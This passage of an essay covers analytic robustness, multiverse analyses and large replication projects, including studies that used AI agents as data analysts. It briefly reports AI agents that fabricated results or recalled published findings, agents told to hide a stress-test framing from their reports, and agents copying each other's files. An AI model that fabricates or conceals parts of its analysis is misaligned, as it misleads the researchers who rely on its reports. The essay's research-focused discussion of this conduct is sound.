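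Each of these projects used one dataset, so none can show how common such disagreement is. SCORE's robustness study, by Balazs Aczel and colleagues, was designed to cover more ground. The organisers drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and picked one claim from each. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data for each claim, and peers assessed whether their statistics were appropriate. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* gives these results:

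| Outcome | Share of reanalyses |
|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

The standardised effect in the drug trial is 0.3, so the narrow tolerance would accept a reanalysis that gave between 2.5 and 3.5 points. The statistician who put the twelve patients back got 2.3, which would fail the narrow tolerance but pass the broad one, which runs from 1 to 5 points. The broad tolerance is very generous for smaller effects. If the original effect was 0.1, a reanalysis could find a small effect in the opposite direction and still count as a match.

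The 74 percent is fairly reassuring, and reversals were rare. But about one reanalysis in four did not support the published conclusion, despite using the same data. Aczel and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and recommend that readers not assume a result from a single analysis is robust.

### AI systems as analysts

Few researchers can organise 29 teams, let alone 164. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents. They gave the agents one hypothesis to test on each of three datasets: Silberzahn's football data, a trial of AI coding assistants, and a long-running American election survey. They fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree merely because they were answering different questions. Four language models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family ran 4,946 analyses in total.

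In early trials, some agents invented their results and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. An AI auditor therefore read the complete record of every run and compared the report with the computations. About 67 percent of the runs passed, but their results still varied widely, and on the election survey they differed in the direction of the effect.

The agents worked under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis probably false, and one called it true. The fourth described the task as a stress test and asked for an exhaustive search for the most favourable defensible analysis. The fifth added that only reaching this goal mattered and that the report must not mention the stress test.

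Runs under the fifth set of instructions supported the hypothesis much more often than runs under the sceptical set. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the coding trial. Calling the hypothesis true or false made only a modest difference on its own, so most of the shift came from telling agents to search. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the runs under the fifth set and 21 percent under the sceptical set, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

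Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. Its own runs failed the audit 18 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 48 percent for the other models. The experiment can't show whether Sonnet was the best analyst or was lenient towards work that resembled its own.

Bertran and colleagues also used this variation to test whether a written method was specific enough. They gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them decide whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the missing details had mattered little. If the estimates had scattered, the team would have known that its description was too vague.

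Written reports omit many of the analytic decisions behind a finding. Balaji and colleagues took 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 human ones, and had language models extract every analytic decision from the code. The reports alone would have revealed about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53 percent in the human ones. Balaji and colleagues also identified 17 choices that many analysts faced and resolved differently. Of these, the method of calculating standard errors had the most influence on whether an AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported, and few readers of a paper would think to question it.

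Even so, those 17 choices predicted only about 26 percent of the variation in the AI analysts' verdicts and 3 percent of the variation in their estimated odds ratios. Much of the disagreement must come from rarer choices or combinations the statistical model missed. A multiverse analysis that varies only a few obvious choices could therefore make a result look more stable than it is.

### Agreement by imitation

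Gao and Xiao tested whether AI analysts that review each other's work would settle on the best method. They repeated Menkveld's exercise with 150 Claude agents, which tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

On most questions, one or two choices accounted for much of the disagreement. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both can be right, because fewer shares can be worth more money if the share price rises. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95 percent of the variation in the answers about volume.

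The agents then revised their work after written reviews from other AI agents. Although 42 percent of them changed how they measured something, the spread of results stayed almost the same. In the last round, every agent saw the five top-rated reports. Within the measures on which agents converged, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent, but mostly because agents copied those reports. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Since agents switched in both directions, they probably weren't discovering the better measure.

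Organisers who want independent analyses therefore have to isolate the agents. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's files. Even isolated agents can make the same choices. All 150 chose the same broad method, a regression line through time, and none chose the relative-change method that 58 percent of Menkveld's human teams had used. Gao and Xiao suspect that the wording of the agents' instructions was partly responsible. Choices also varied by model. All the agents running on Opus picked one standard measure of market efficiency, and 87 percent of those running on Sonnet picked another, so a hundred copies of one model may disagree much less than a mixed group.

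### Multiverse analyses of published papers

Since many of the 150 agents repeated each other's choices, Gao and Xiao next tried listing the choices once. Their method divides the work so that no agent checks its own output:

1. One agent reads a paper, its data and its code, and lists the choices and the options for each.
2. A second agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It selects the combinations to run and the statistical test to use before anyone has seen an alternative estimate.
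3. A third agent runs the selected combinations.
4. A fourth agent reviews the code, and serious errors must be fixed before the results count.

They applied the method to ten published studies from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in total. The median cost was $56 per paper. The agents reproduced the main result of all ten, but the results then fared very differently when the analysis changed. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a claim if its estimate had the published direction and a p-value below 0.05. Four of the papers, which they identify only by letter, show the range:

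| Paper | Published direction | Published direction and significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How the authors defined the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether the test treated units in one area as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether the comparison group included units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | The form in which the treatment entered the model |

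Paper C studied a treatment applied to whole areas but calculated its p-value as if smaller units within an area were independent. This is like giving a drug to everyone at five clinics and a placebo to everyone at five others, then counting the 200 patients as 200 independent cases. When the agents accounted for the dependence within areas, the p-value of the paper's own estimate rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The estimate hardly depended on the other analysis choices, so the study still provides weak evidence.

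Five of the ten papers also made a specific robustness claim that their own data did not support. One reported similar results after leaving out some of the treated groups, but when the agents left those groups out, the effect fell to almost zero.

These percentages do not describe published research in general, since Gao and Xiao picked only five of the ten papers at random. They also keep the papers' names, the grids and the full assessments confidential to protect the original authors, so outsiders can't check whether the agents judged any particular paper fairly.

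*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, by the same two researchers, applies a similar method to 324 papers, with 62,409 specifications in total. The papers study natural experiments, events such as a new state law that affect some firms and not others. For the average claim of an effect in a given direction, 68 percent of specifications gave an estimate in that direction, and 25 percent gave one that was also statistically significant (p < 0.10).

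Some of the apparent fragility behind the 25 percent figure probably comes from differences between the original data and the data the agents rebuilt. They found the original authors' data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild most of the other datasets from commercial and public databases. They reproduced 42 percent of the main estimates overall, but 15 of 18 (83 percent) where they had the authors' materials. The claims they reproduced had average support of 41 percent, compared with 14 percent for the others.

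Of the reproduced claims, 81 percent held under the original specification, with the statistical test that the agents had selected. Average support fell to 64 percent when one choice was changed and to 47 percent when three or more were changed. Authors who searched for a significant result would produce this pattern, but so would honest authors who chose the most suitable analysis, because the alternatives would then be noisier. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* similarly notes that a true effect can lose significance under options that add noise, and warns against expecting a credible study to pass in every specification.

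### Which analyses count

In the invented trial, 46 percent of the specifications were significant, but a critic could reasonably object to some of them. Eight use a patient's last score before stopping, which assumes that the disease did not change afterwards. Without those eight, 7 of the remaining 16 are significant. Another critic would say that the analysis should include every randomised patient whose final score is available. That would leave only the eight specifications with final-visit scores, none of which is significant. A defender of the drug might insist that only patients who took their tablets can show what the tablets do, and would find 7 of 8 specifications significant.

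If the second critic is right, the 46 percent figure mixes eight good analyses with sixteen bad ones, so it is not a cautious compromise between the two camps. Simonsohn and colleagues warned about this, and proposed that each specification should be a justified test of the claim, statistically valid, and not redundant. The last condition matters because every specification counts equally. An analyst can raise the share that supports the claim by adding near-copies of a favourable option, even though they add no information, and a hostile analyst can lower it by adding noisy measures.

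Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that most multiverse analyses do not justify their alternatives, and that a large uncurated collection can become an analytic "black hole". The AI studies lend some support to this objection. When Gao and Xiao repeated their ten assessments with a model from another company, the two models gave the same rating to only 66 percent of the options both had listed, and the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers.

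Paper H, one of the disputed cases, used random assignment across a small number of groups. The first model used a test that redraws the random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. The second model used a resampling method designed for small numbers of groups and found 38 percent support. For Paper I, the second model did not control for an existing difference in trends between the groups and found 46 percent support, compared with the first model's 10 percent.

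Disagreements about validity may matter less on average. In the finance study, agents also ran the grids with any of the original authors' options that the auditing agent had excluded restored. Among the 251 claims where this was possible, average support rose only from 23 to 26 percent. But a reader usually wants to know about one paper, and a single decision about validity can determine that paper's outcome.

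The best remedy is to report results separately for each disputed option, with the reasons for including it. A doctor learns much more from "The benefit is significant only if you leave out the patients who stopped" than from "46 percent". Separate reporting also leaves the judgement about those patients to people who know the disease.

### Flaws that every analysis shares

A multiverse analysis measures only the uncertainty that comes from analytic choices. Each estimate can be written as:

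estimate = true effect + error in the data + error from the analytic choices

The last term varies between specifications, but they largely share the error in the data. Suppose the drug does nothing and the tablet software added 3 points to every final score in the drug group. All the analyses that compare final scores will then show a benefit of roughly 3 points. Running a thousand more of them won't bring the average closer to zero, and if the analysts agree closely, the false result will look especially solid.

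Analysts can sometimes find such a flaw by running a different test on the same data. In Gao and Xiao's Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published claim. When the agents tested for an effect at a time before the treatment could have had one, 90 of those 91 found it, so the groups had evidently differed from the start. This check was possible because the dataset included measurements from before the treatment. It would not work if the patients in the drug group began physiotherapy on the same day as the drug and nobody recorded it, because the physiotherapy would not have affected their earlier scores.

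A finding can do well in reanalysis and still fail in new data. In 2011 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported that psychology papers whose authors shared their data contained fewer statistical errors. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* describes a later team's checks on that finding. The team reproduced the original results exactly, and most specifications in a multiverse analysis supported them, though one result depended on how the variance was estimated. But when the team tested the same relationships in data from another study, the results did not support the original conclusions. The second dataset could be the misleading one, but further analysis of the first would not have revealed the conflict.

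## How a replication is run and judged

Reanalyzing a dataset cannot remove errors in its measurements, so someone eventually has to collect other evidence. In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) raise two awkward questions: what it means to repeat a study's method, and which results count as "the same". A replication team has to answer the first question before it starts, and it should answer the second then too.

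### Turning a paper into a protocol

The team first picks one claim. A paper on the invented drug trial might claim that the drug slowed the disease, worked best in younger patients and lowered the level of a protein in the blood. Any of these could be true without the others. A testable version of the main claim is that patients who take this dose for a year lose fewer points on the 100-point scale than patients who take a placebo.

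Which claim a team chooses to replicate affects what a failure would mean. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026), 56 laboratories in Brazil repeated experiments from the country's biomedical literature. The coordinators chose the first statistically significant comparison in each selected article. Fairly often this comparison came from a preliminary experiment or tested a low dose, so a failure to replicate it didn't necessarily threaten the article's main conclusion.

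Next, the team decides which features of the original study matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the SCORE replication study, gives the example of a 2009 American experiment that showed people President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the claim is about Obama, the replication has to use him again, but if it is about sitting leaders, using him would be a mistake because he is no longer in office. In the drug trial, presumably the dose and the stage of the disease matter and the colour of the tablets doesn't. These are guesses about how the drug works, and they can be wrong.

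The team also needs materials and instructions. SCORE's teams obtained them from the original authors whenever they could. The Brazilian coordinators wrote each protocol from the published article and left gaps where the article lacked details. The laboratories filled the gaps without knowing which article the experiment came from or what the original result was. SCORE's approach gives the original claim a better chance of replicating. Working from the article also tests whether the published description is good enough for another laboratory to use.

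Outside experts then review the protocol. In SCORE, an independent editor managed the review, at least one original author took part if willing, and the team then preregistered the approved design. Original authors who have approved a protocol will find it harder to dismiss the result later. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains that in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers, a journal had to accept each protocol for publication before the laboratory work could begin.

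### How many patients to recruit

A replication team needs enough patients to detect the effect if it exists. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of patients in each is:

n = 2(1.96 + z)² / d²

Here d is the standardised effect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance threshold, and z depends on the power the team wants (1.28 for 90 percent power). The published effect is 3 points with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.3 and the formula gives 234 patients per group. If the drug really saves only 1.5 points, d is 0.15 and the team needs 934 per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample because the formula divides by the square of d.

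| True difference | Per group, 80% power | Per group, 90% power | Per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 175 | 234 | 289 |
| 1.5 points | 698 | 934 | 1,156 |

With 250 patients per group, the second team in the invented example had 92 percent power to detect the published effect but only 39 percent power to detect an effect half as large.

Real replications face the same difficulty. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect the original effect, but a study with that much power has only about 64 percent if the true effect is half the published one. Sometimes a team can't calculate the power even for the published effect from public information. In the cancer project, the necessary data were public for just 4 of the 193 experiments the team had planned to repeat.

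### Collecting the data

Laboratories rarely manage to follow a protocol exactly. The Brazilian coordinators recorded departures from the registered plan in 95 percent of replications. The most common cause was a problem with the experiment itself, such as cells that did not grow under the conditions described in the original article.

Someone therefore has to decide whether each experiment was still a fair test. Judges who know the result may excuse sloppy work that gave the expected answer and reject careful work that didn't. The Brazilian project had a committee decide without seeing the results. The committee accepted 90 of 143 replications, covering 45 experiments. Including the rejected replications would have changed the success rates very little.

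Replicators make ordinary mistakes too. After releasing a first version of their paper, the Brazilian coordinators found errors in how they had compiled the data and had to revise 26 replications. A replication needs its own evidence package for the same reasons the original does.

### SCORE's results

SCORE's teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 151 claims replicated, or 55.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 49.2 to 60.9 percent).

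Some papers contributed several claims, so SCORE also calculated a rate in which every paper counts equally. A paper with three claims, two of which replicated, counted as two-thirds of a success. By this measure, 80.8 of the 164 papers replicated, or 49.3 percent. Another 40.4 percent showed no significant effect, and 9.7 percent showed a significant effect with a different pattern from the original.

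The effects were also smaller in the replications. SCORE converted most of them to a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. (The drug trial's 3 points would be an r of about 0.15.) The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. The square of r, which is the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, fell by 82 percent.

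Success rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education, but education had only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain differences of this size. Replications using newly collected data succeeded about as often (47.8 percent of papers) as those using existing data (51.4 percent).

These rates may not hold for the whole literature. SCORE drew its eligible papers at random, but teams then chose the ones they had the money and expertise to replicate. Nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate more or less often than cheap ones.

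### Why the measures of success disagree

SCORE applied 13 yes-or-no measures to the same replications, and between 28.6 and 74.8 percent of papers passed, depending on the measure. The invented drug trial shows how this can happen. The original found a benefit of 3 points (interval 0.2 to 5.8) and the replication found 1 point (interval −0.8 to 2.8). Here are seven of the measures:

| Measure | Invented replication | SCORE papers that pass |
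|---|---|---|
| Both studies pooled give a significant effect | Passes: 1.6 points, p = 0.04 | 75% |
| "Small telescopes": the replication doesn't rule out an effect that the original could have detected | Passes | 69% |
| Replication estimate lies in the prediction interval | Passes: −0.3 to 6.3 | 51% |
| Replication is significant, with the same pattern | Fails: p = 0.26 | 49% |
| The two p-values add up to less than 0.07 | Fails: 0.30 | 42% |
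| Replication estimate lies in the original's confidence interval | Passes | 39% |
| Original estimate lies in the replication's confidence interval | Fails | 29% |

A replication passes the significance test if its data alone can distinguish the effect from zero, however small the effect is. A replication with 20,000 patients that found a benefit of 0.3 points would pass, even though the original team reported a benefit ten times as large.

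The two confidence-interval measures compare effect sizes instead. Each treats one study's estimate as exact and uses only the other study's uncertainty, so the two measures can disagree. The original trial was small, and its wide interval includes the new estimate of 1 point, but the larger replication has a narrower interval that excludes the original estimate of 3 points. Under both measures, a replication also fails if it finds a much larger effect than the original did.

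A prediction interval allows for the uncertainty in both studies. It is the range in which the second estimate should fall 95 percent of the time if both trials measure the same true effect. For the drug, the interval includes zero, so a replication that found no benefit would pass. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, point out the irony that a less precise original finding is harder to contradict.

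The small-telescopes measure also starts from the original study's power to detect an effect. With 100 patients per group, the first trial would have had a 33 percent chance of detecting a benefit of about 2.2 points. The replication fails only if its estimate is significantly below 2.2 points, and with this sample, an estimate of 1 point is not significantly lower.

Pooling the original and replication results is the most lenient measure, because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. This is reasonable if the original team reported everything it did, but it is a poor way to check a finding that an AI system may have picked from a hundred unlogged runs, because the pooled estimate includes the lucky run.

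SCORE's researchers do not recommend any single measure for every purpose. When they asked the replicating teams or project coordinators for their own verdicts, these matched the significance test almost perfectly. That seems a pity, since the test discards so much information. It would be better to report both estimates with their intervals and to state in advance the smallest benefit that would matter to patients. If that is 2 points, the second trial is inconclusive, because its interval extends to 2.8.

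### Results from laboratory biology

The cancer project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, testing 158 effects. The team could compare the original and replication numbers directly for 97 positive effects. Only 43 percent of these were significant in the same direction when replicated, although about 87 percent should have been if the original estimates were right. The median effect was 85 percent smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. Eighty percent of the original findings of no effect passed most of the project's criteria, compared with 40 percent of the positive findings.

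Only 12 percent of positive effects from animal experiments were significant in the same direction when replicated, against 54 percent for other experiments. Errington, Mathur and colleagues attribute this to the smaller original effects in animals, since effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups. Their data also give some reason to distrust the original animal experiments. None of the 15 reported blinding, which keeps researchers from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one reported assigning animals at random.

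The Brazilian project used three common methods, which measure cell survival, gene activity and anxiety in rodents. Its success rate ranged from 20 percent, when success meant a significant pooled result in the same direction as the original, to 44 percent, under a version of the prediction-interval measure.

Low power explains some of the Brazilian failures. The coordinators had aimed for 95 percent power in each replication, but measurements typically varied much more than in the original experiments. If the standard deviation in the second drug trial had been 18 points instead of 10, its power to detect a 3-point benefit would have fallen from 92 to 46 percent. The replicating laboratories may have had less control over their experiments, or the original articles may have understated the variation, for example by dropping outliers. Among experiments that still had adequate power, success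 rates were between 26 and 38 percent, so low power can't be the whole explanation.

### What a failure can mean

A replication can miss a real effect by bad luck. The p-values of the cancer project's failed replications were spread widely, roughly as they would be if the effects did not exist. If many of the failures had been near misses, the p-values should have bunched just above 0.05. But 79 percent of the numerical positive effects went in the original direction, compared with the roughly half expected from pure noise. The most likely explanation is a mixture of false findings and real effects that the original papers exaggerated.

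Selection produces such exaggeration even when nobody behaves badly. In a trial with 100 patients per group, a difference must reach about 2.8 points to be significant. Suppose the drug's true benefit is 1.5 points. Most trials of that size will find no significant difference, and the significant differences that do turn up will average about 3.5 points. If journals publish only the significant trials, and replicators choose only published positive results, nearly every replication will find a smaller effect than the original trial did.

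SCORE's researchers had chosen positive claims, and they tried to find out how much this added to the selection that authors and journals had already made. They recorded every outcome in a sample of 200 papers and found that 89.6 percent of the claims were significant, so their own choice had added only a little.

When a finding fails to replicate, its defenders often suggest that the new study differed from the original in some way that nobody had thought important. Psychologists call this a hidden moderator, meaning an unrecognised condition on which the effect depends. For example, a drug might work only in the early stages of a disease, and the second team might have recruited patients in later stages.

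Different conditions sometimes do explain a weaker result, but there is good reason not to accept them as a general excuse. Random differences should strengthen effects about as often as they weaken them, yet 94 of the 97 cancer effects and 41 of the 45 Brazilian ones were smaller in the replication. A defender could reply that the original team had adjusted its methods until the effect was strong, so almost any change would weaken it. If so, the published claim should have been much narrower.

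Psychologists have also tested whether flawed protocols explain failed replications. Charles Ebersole and colleagues chose ten replications, all but one of them failures, whose methods the original authors had criticised. They ran each one again with both the criticised protocol and an improved one that experts had reviewed. According to Errington, Mathur and colleagues, the improved protocols did no better. In the cancer project, replication success was not consistently linked to whether the original authors shared materials or how helpfully they answered questions, though the sample was too small to rule out a link.

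The Brazilian results don't rule out hidden conditions, because laboratories following the same protocol got considerably different results. But the original results differed from the replications by more than the replications differed from one another, which suggests that something was wrong with the originals.

A proposed hidden moderator is a new hypothesis that researchers can test. If the proposed moderator is early treatment, a third trial can randomise both early and late patients and compare the benefit between them. Until someone runs that test, the suggestion is no reason to restore confidence in the original claim.

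### The experimenter's regress

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins described a circular problem he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists judge whether an experiment was done properly by checking whether it gave the right result. But when they disagree about the right result, they need a properly done experiment to settle it.

Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber could say that their detectors were not good enough, and nobody could point to a confirmed gravitational wave to prove him wrong. Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not have ended the dispute. He contrasted this with building a laser, where everyone can agree whether the finished device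 works.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that physicists had independent ways to judge the detectors. They fed in artificial pulses of known energy, and the critics' methods found these more reliably than Weber's did. Weber had also reported matching signals in his own recordings and another laboratory's, but a mix-up over time zones meant that the signals were about four hours apart. Collins objected that artificial pulses are a fair test only if real gravitational waves resemble them. He is right that calibration relies on this assumption, but people can examine it separately from the disputed result. In 2010 the managers of the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors secretly inserted a fake signal, and their analysts found it, five years before the detectors recorded a real one.

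A drug trial can break the circle in a similar way by including a third group that takes a drug already known to work. If the trial detects the known drug's benefit but finds none from the new drug, critics can't easily blame the measurements. The Brazilian committee's blind judgements also helped, because its members could not use the result to decide whether an experiment was valid. They did not fully solve the problem, since some faults emerged only when the laboratories discussed their results.

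The regress also affects how many attempts a laboratory should make. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* distinguishes "one-shot" replications, which fix the protocol in advance, from "best-shot" ones, in which the laboratory keeps adjusting the method. A single attempt may fail because the laboratory has not yet mastered the technique. But a laboratory that adjusts its method until it gets the published answer has assumed the result it was supposed to test. The sensible compromise is to practise on a result nobody disputes, then register the protocol for the disputed one.

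### What one replication is worth

One replication does not prove a finding. After dozens of experiments, Errington, Mathur and colleagues said they had "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings".

How much a replication changes the probability that a finding is true depends heavily on its power to detect a realistic effect. In the earlier calculation, a failed replication with 90 percent power cut that probability from 64 to 15 percent. If the true effect is half the published size, the second drug trial had only 39 percent power, and its failure should lower the same 64 percent only to about 53. Someone who designs a replication around an exaggerated estimate may therefore learn little from a negative result.

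Whether the remaining doubt matters depends on how people plan to use the finding. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects treatments for clinical trials. The cancer project's results suggest that this research passes many findings that don't hold up, but Kane and Kimmelman stress that its performance needs more study, including how often it screens out treatments with real effects. A laboratory choosing its next experiment can act on weaker evidence than a doctor prescribing a drug. The two invented trials are not enough for the doctor, and a third would need nearly 1,900 patients to have 90 percent power to detect a 1.5-point benefit.

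## The cost and speed of replication

Most published findings are never tested in a second study, let alone in a third study as large as the one the invented drug needs. The best evidence on what replication costs and how often teams finish it comes from projects that tried to repeat many studies at once.

### What the large projects completed

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which reported in 2015, repeated studies from three leading journals. Many Labs 2 (2018) tested fewer findings, but each in dozens of laboratories. The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur founded, holds one-day events where small teams check published papers. The teams mostly reanalyse the original data, which is much quicker than repeating a study.

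| Project | Dates | People | Money | Planned or started | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 2011–2015 | 270 authors | Largely volunteers' time | 113 replications started | 100 |
| Many Labs 2 | Reported in 2018 | 186 researchers | Largely volunteers' time | 28 findings | 28 |
| Cancer biology project | 2013–2020 | 48 laboratories and companies | About $53,000 per experiment | 193 experiments planned, 76 started | 50 |
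| Brazilian initiative | 2018–2024 | 213 researchers | About $208,000 | 180 replications of 60 experiments planned | 143, of 56 experiments |
| SCORE replications | 2019–2026 | 865 in all of SCORE | DARPA funding | 198 papers started | 164 |
| Institute for Replication | From 2022 | Teams of three to five | About a day per team | One paper per team | 110 papers by 2024 |

The Brazilian budget works out at about $1,450 per completed replication, a small fraction of the cost in the cancer project, but the comparison isn't fair. Errington and colleagues hired contract research companies and university service facilities, and many of their experiments involved growing tumours in mice. Ordinary university laboratories did the Brazilian work, and the grant probably didn't cover all of their staff and equipment.

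The Brazilian project was also late. eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research* announced a grant of one million reais and expected results in 2021. Instituto Serrapilheira's *Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* says the work ended in the first half of 2024, and in eLife's *Reproducibility* the coordinators put the final budget at about 1.2 million reais. Of the 97 laboratories that signed up, 75 joined and 56 finished. According to C2PO, a University of São Paulo website, those 56 laboratories included 213 researchers.

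SCORE began with 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams started on 198 and completed 164, or 83 percent. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* counts a replication as started as soon as a team began drafting its preregistration. Teams never started on 87 percent of the eligible papers, because each paper needed a team with the right interests, skills, equipment and money. Completion also varied by field, with teams finishing 58 of the 65 psychology papers they started but only 18 of the 28 in sociology.

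The Center for Open Science counts 865 collaborators across the whole SCORE programme, including the reproductions and reanalyses, so the 164 replications took less labour than that figure suggests. Still, SCORE was one of the largest efforts of its kind, and it replicated about 23 papers a year over about seven years.

### Why attempts stall

Most of the experiments that the cancer project did not complete never reached the laboratory. The team dropped 83 experiments after exchanges with the original authors. A journal accepted plans for 87 of the rest, and laboratories started 76 of those.

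Missing information was the most common obstacle. Errington and colleagues could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments using only the published papers. They asked the original authors for help, but for 32 percent of the experiments the authors did not reply or gave no useful help. Some questioned the value of replication and declined to help.

Getting materials caused further delays. For 136 experiments the team needed something it couldn't buy, such as a particular cell line or strain of mouse, and the original authors offered to share at least some of it for 94. One group agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the two institutions had still not agreed on the paperwork, so the replicators built the plasmid themselves.

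Animal and patient studies also need ethics approval, and its terms can shape the experiment. In one of the cancer studies, the rules on when to put the mice down determined how many days the original team kept them. The replicators learned this from that team.

The experiments themselves also ran into problems. One protocol required at least 80 percent of a batch of cancer cells to carry a working copy of an added gene before the cells went into mice. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 percent and gave up as costs rose, so the original claim remained untested. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, work on four papers stopped without producing any results, and work on two more produced only incomplete results.

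Stalled replication attempts use up money that could have funded others. The cancer team abandoned some viable experiments early so that it could afford to finish those already under way.

### How fast AI systems produce studies

Fewer reliable figures are available for AI. Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) independently tested the original AI Scientist and found that a paper took $6 to $15 of computing and about three and a half hours of a person's time. They also judged many of the papers to be poor. Gao and Xiao's 150 AI analysts cost about $10 each and finished in roughly a day. Maier's 936 agents averaged 78 studies a week over twelve weeks. At that rate, they would pass SCORE's total of 164 replications in just over two weeks.

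Company claims are larger and harder to check. When Edison Scientific launched Kosmos in November 2025, it charged $200 per run and said that each run did about six months of a scientist's work, a figure based on users' own estimates. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. After two days, the company's Co-Scientist system ranked the same explanation first among five. But the team had spent much of that decade proving the explanation, which Co-Scientist only proposed. Another laboratory given the same five ideas would still have had to test them.

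The number of manuscripts is also rising. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, 38 percent more than in 2024. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in late 2025 that researchers who appeared to use language models posted about a third more papers on one large preprint server and over 50 percent more on two others. In July 2026, Google DeepMind described scientists using AI to write ever more papers and grant applications, and noted that Britain's Medical Research Council had brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants.

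None of this measures how many new findings AI systems make. NeurIPS was growing quickly before language models could write papers, and researchers who write faster may be publishing work they would otherwise have left unpublished. Two thin papers can also contain less than one good one. Still, the cost of producing a study with a computer seems to have fallen much faster than the cost of repeating one in a laboratory.

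### A growing backlog, and whether it matters

Suppose a field produces 1,000 findings a year and can replicate 25, which is close to SCORE's rate. It checks 2.5 percent of its findings, and the backlog grows by 975 a year, reaching 9,750 after ten years. Doubling the field's capacity would only slow that growth to 950 a year.

The share of findings that are checked falls whenever the number of findings grows faster than the capacity to replicate them. If findings increase by 30 percent a year and replications by 10 percent, after five years the field checks only about 1.1 percent of findings.

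The main objection to this concern is that it makes little difference whether most findings are true, since nobody cites them, builds on them or treats a patient differently because of them. Errington and colleagues accept much of this objection, though they had more reason than most to ask for more replication. They doubt that science needs a dramatic shift towards replication, because only a small part of the literature has much influence on later research and investment.

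The model changes a great deal if it counts only the findings that matter:

| Findings that matter each year | Share that 25 replications can cover | Yearly growth in the backlog that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 975 |
| 100 | 25% | 75 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

If only 20 findings in 1,000 matter, the field can already replicate all of them, with five replications to spare. A large increase in AI-generated papers would not necessarily raise the number that matter, because doctors can adopt only so many treatments a year and companies can develop only so many products.

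This is a strong objection, and it defeats the idea that every paper must be replicated. However, it depends on people being able to tell early which findings will matter. Suppose that soon after publication, editors pick out 16 of the 20 important findings, but also 49 of the others, or 5 percent. If the field spreads its 25 replications at random over these 65, it will test only about six of the 20. Waiting until a finding has become influential makes the choice easier, but by then people have already spent money on it.

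AI systems could also weaken the objection by reading papers that people ignore. A research agent searching the literature may find a paper that no person has read and use its result as a starting point for the next study. If that becomes common, more findings will affect later research.

Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, say that irreproducible preclinical research misdirects $28 billion of biomedical spending. The figure comes from a 2015 paper by Leonard Freedman and colleagues, who estimated how much the United States spends each year on preclinical research that can't be reproduced. Replication can't recover that money, but it can save what others would have spent following up those studies, which for most papers is probably very little and for a few is enormous.

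### What computing can speed up

The cancer project recorded how long each stage took, so it's possible to estimate how much time software could save:

| Stage | Average length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Choosing the paper and writing the protocol | 30 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
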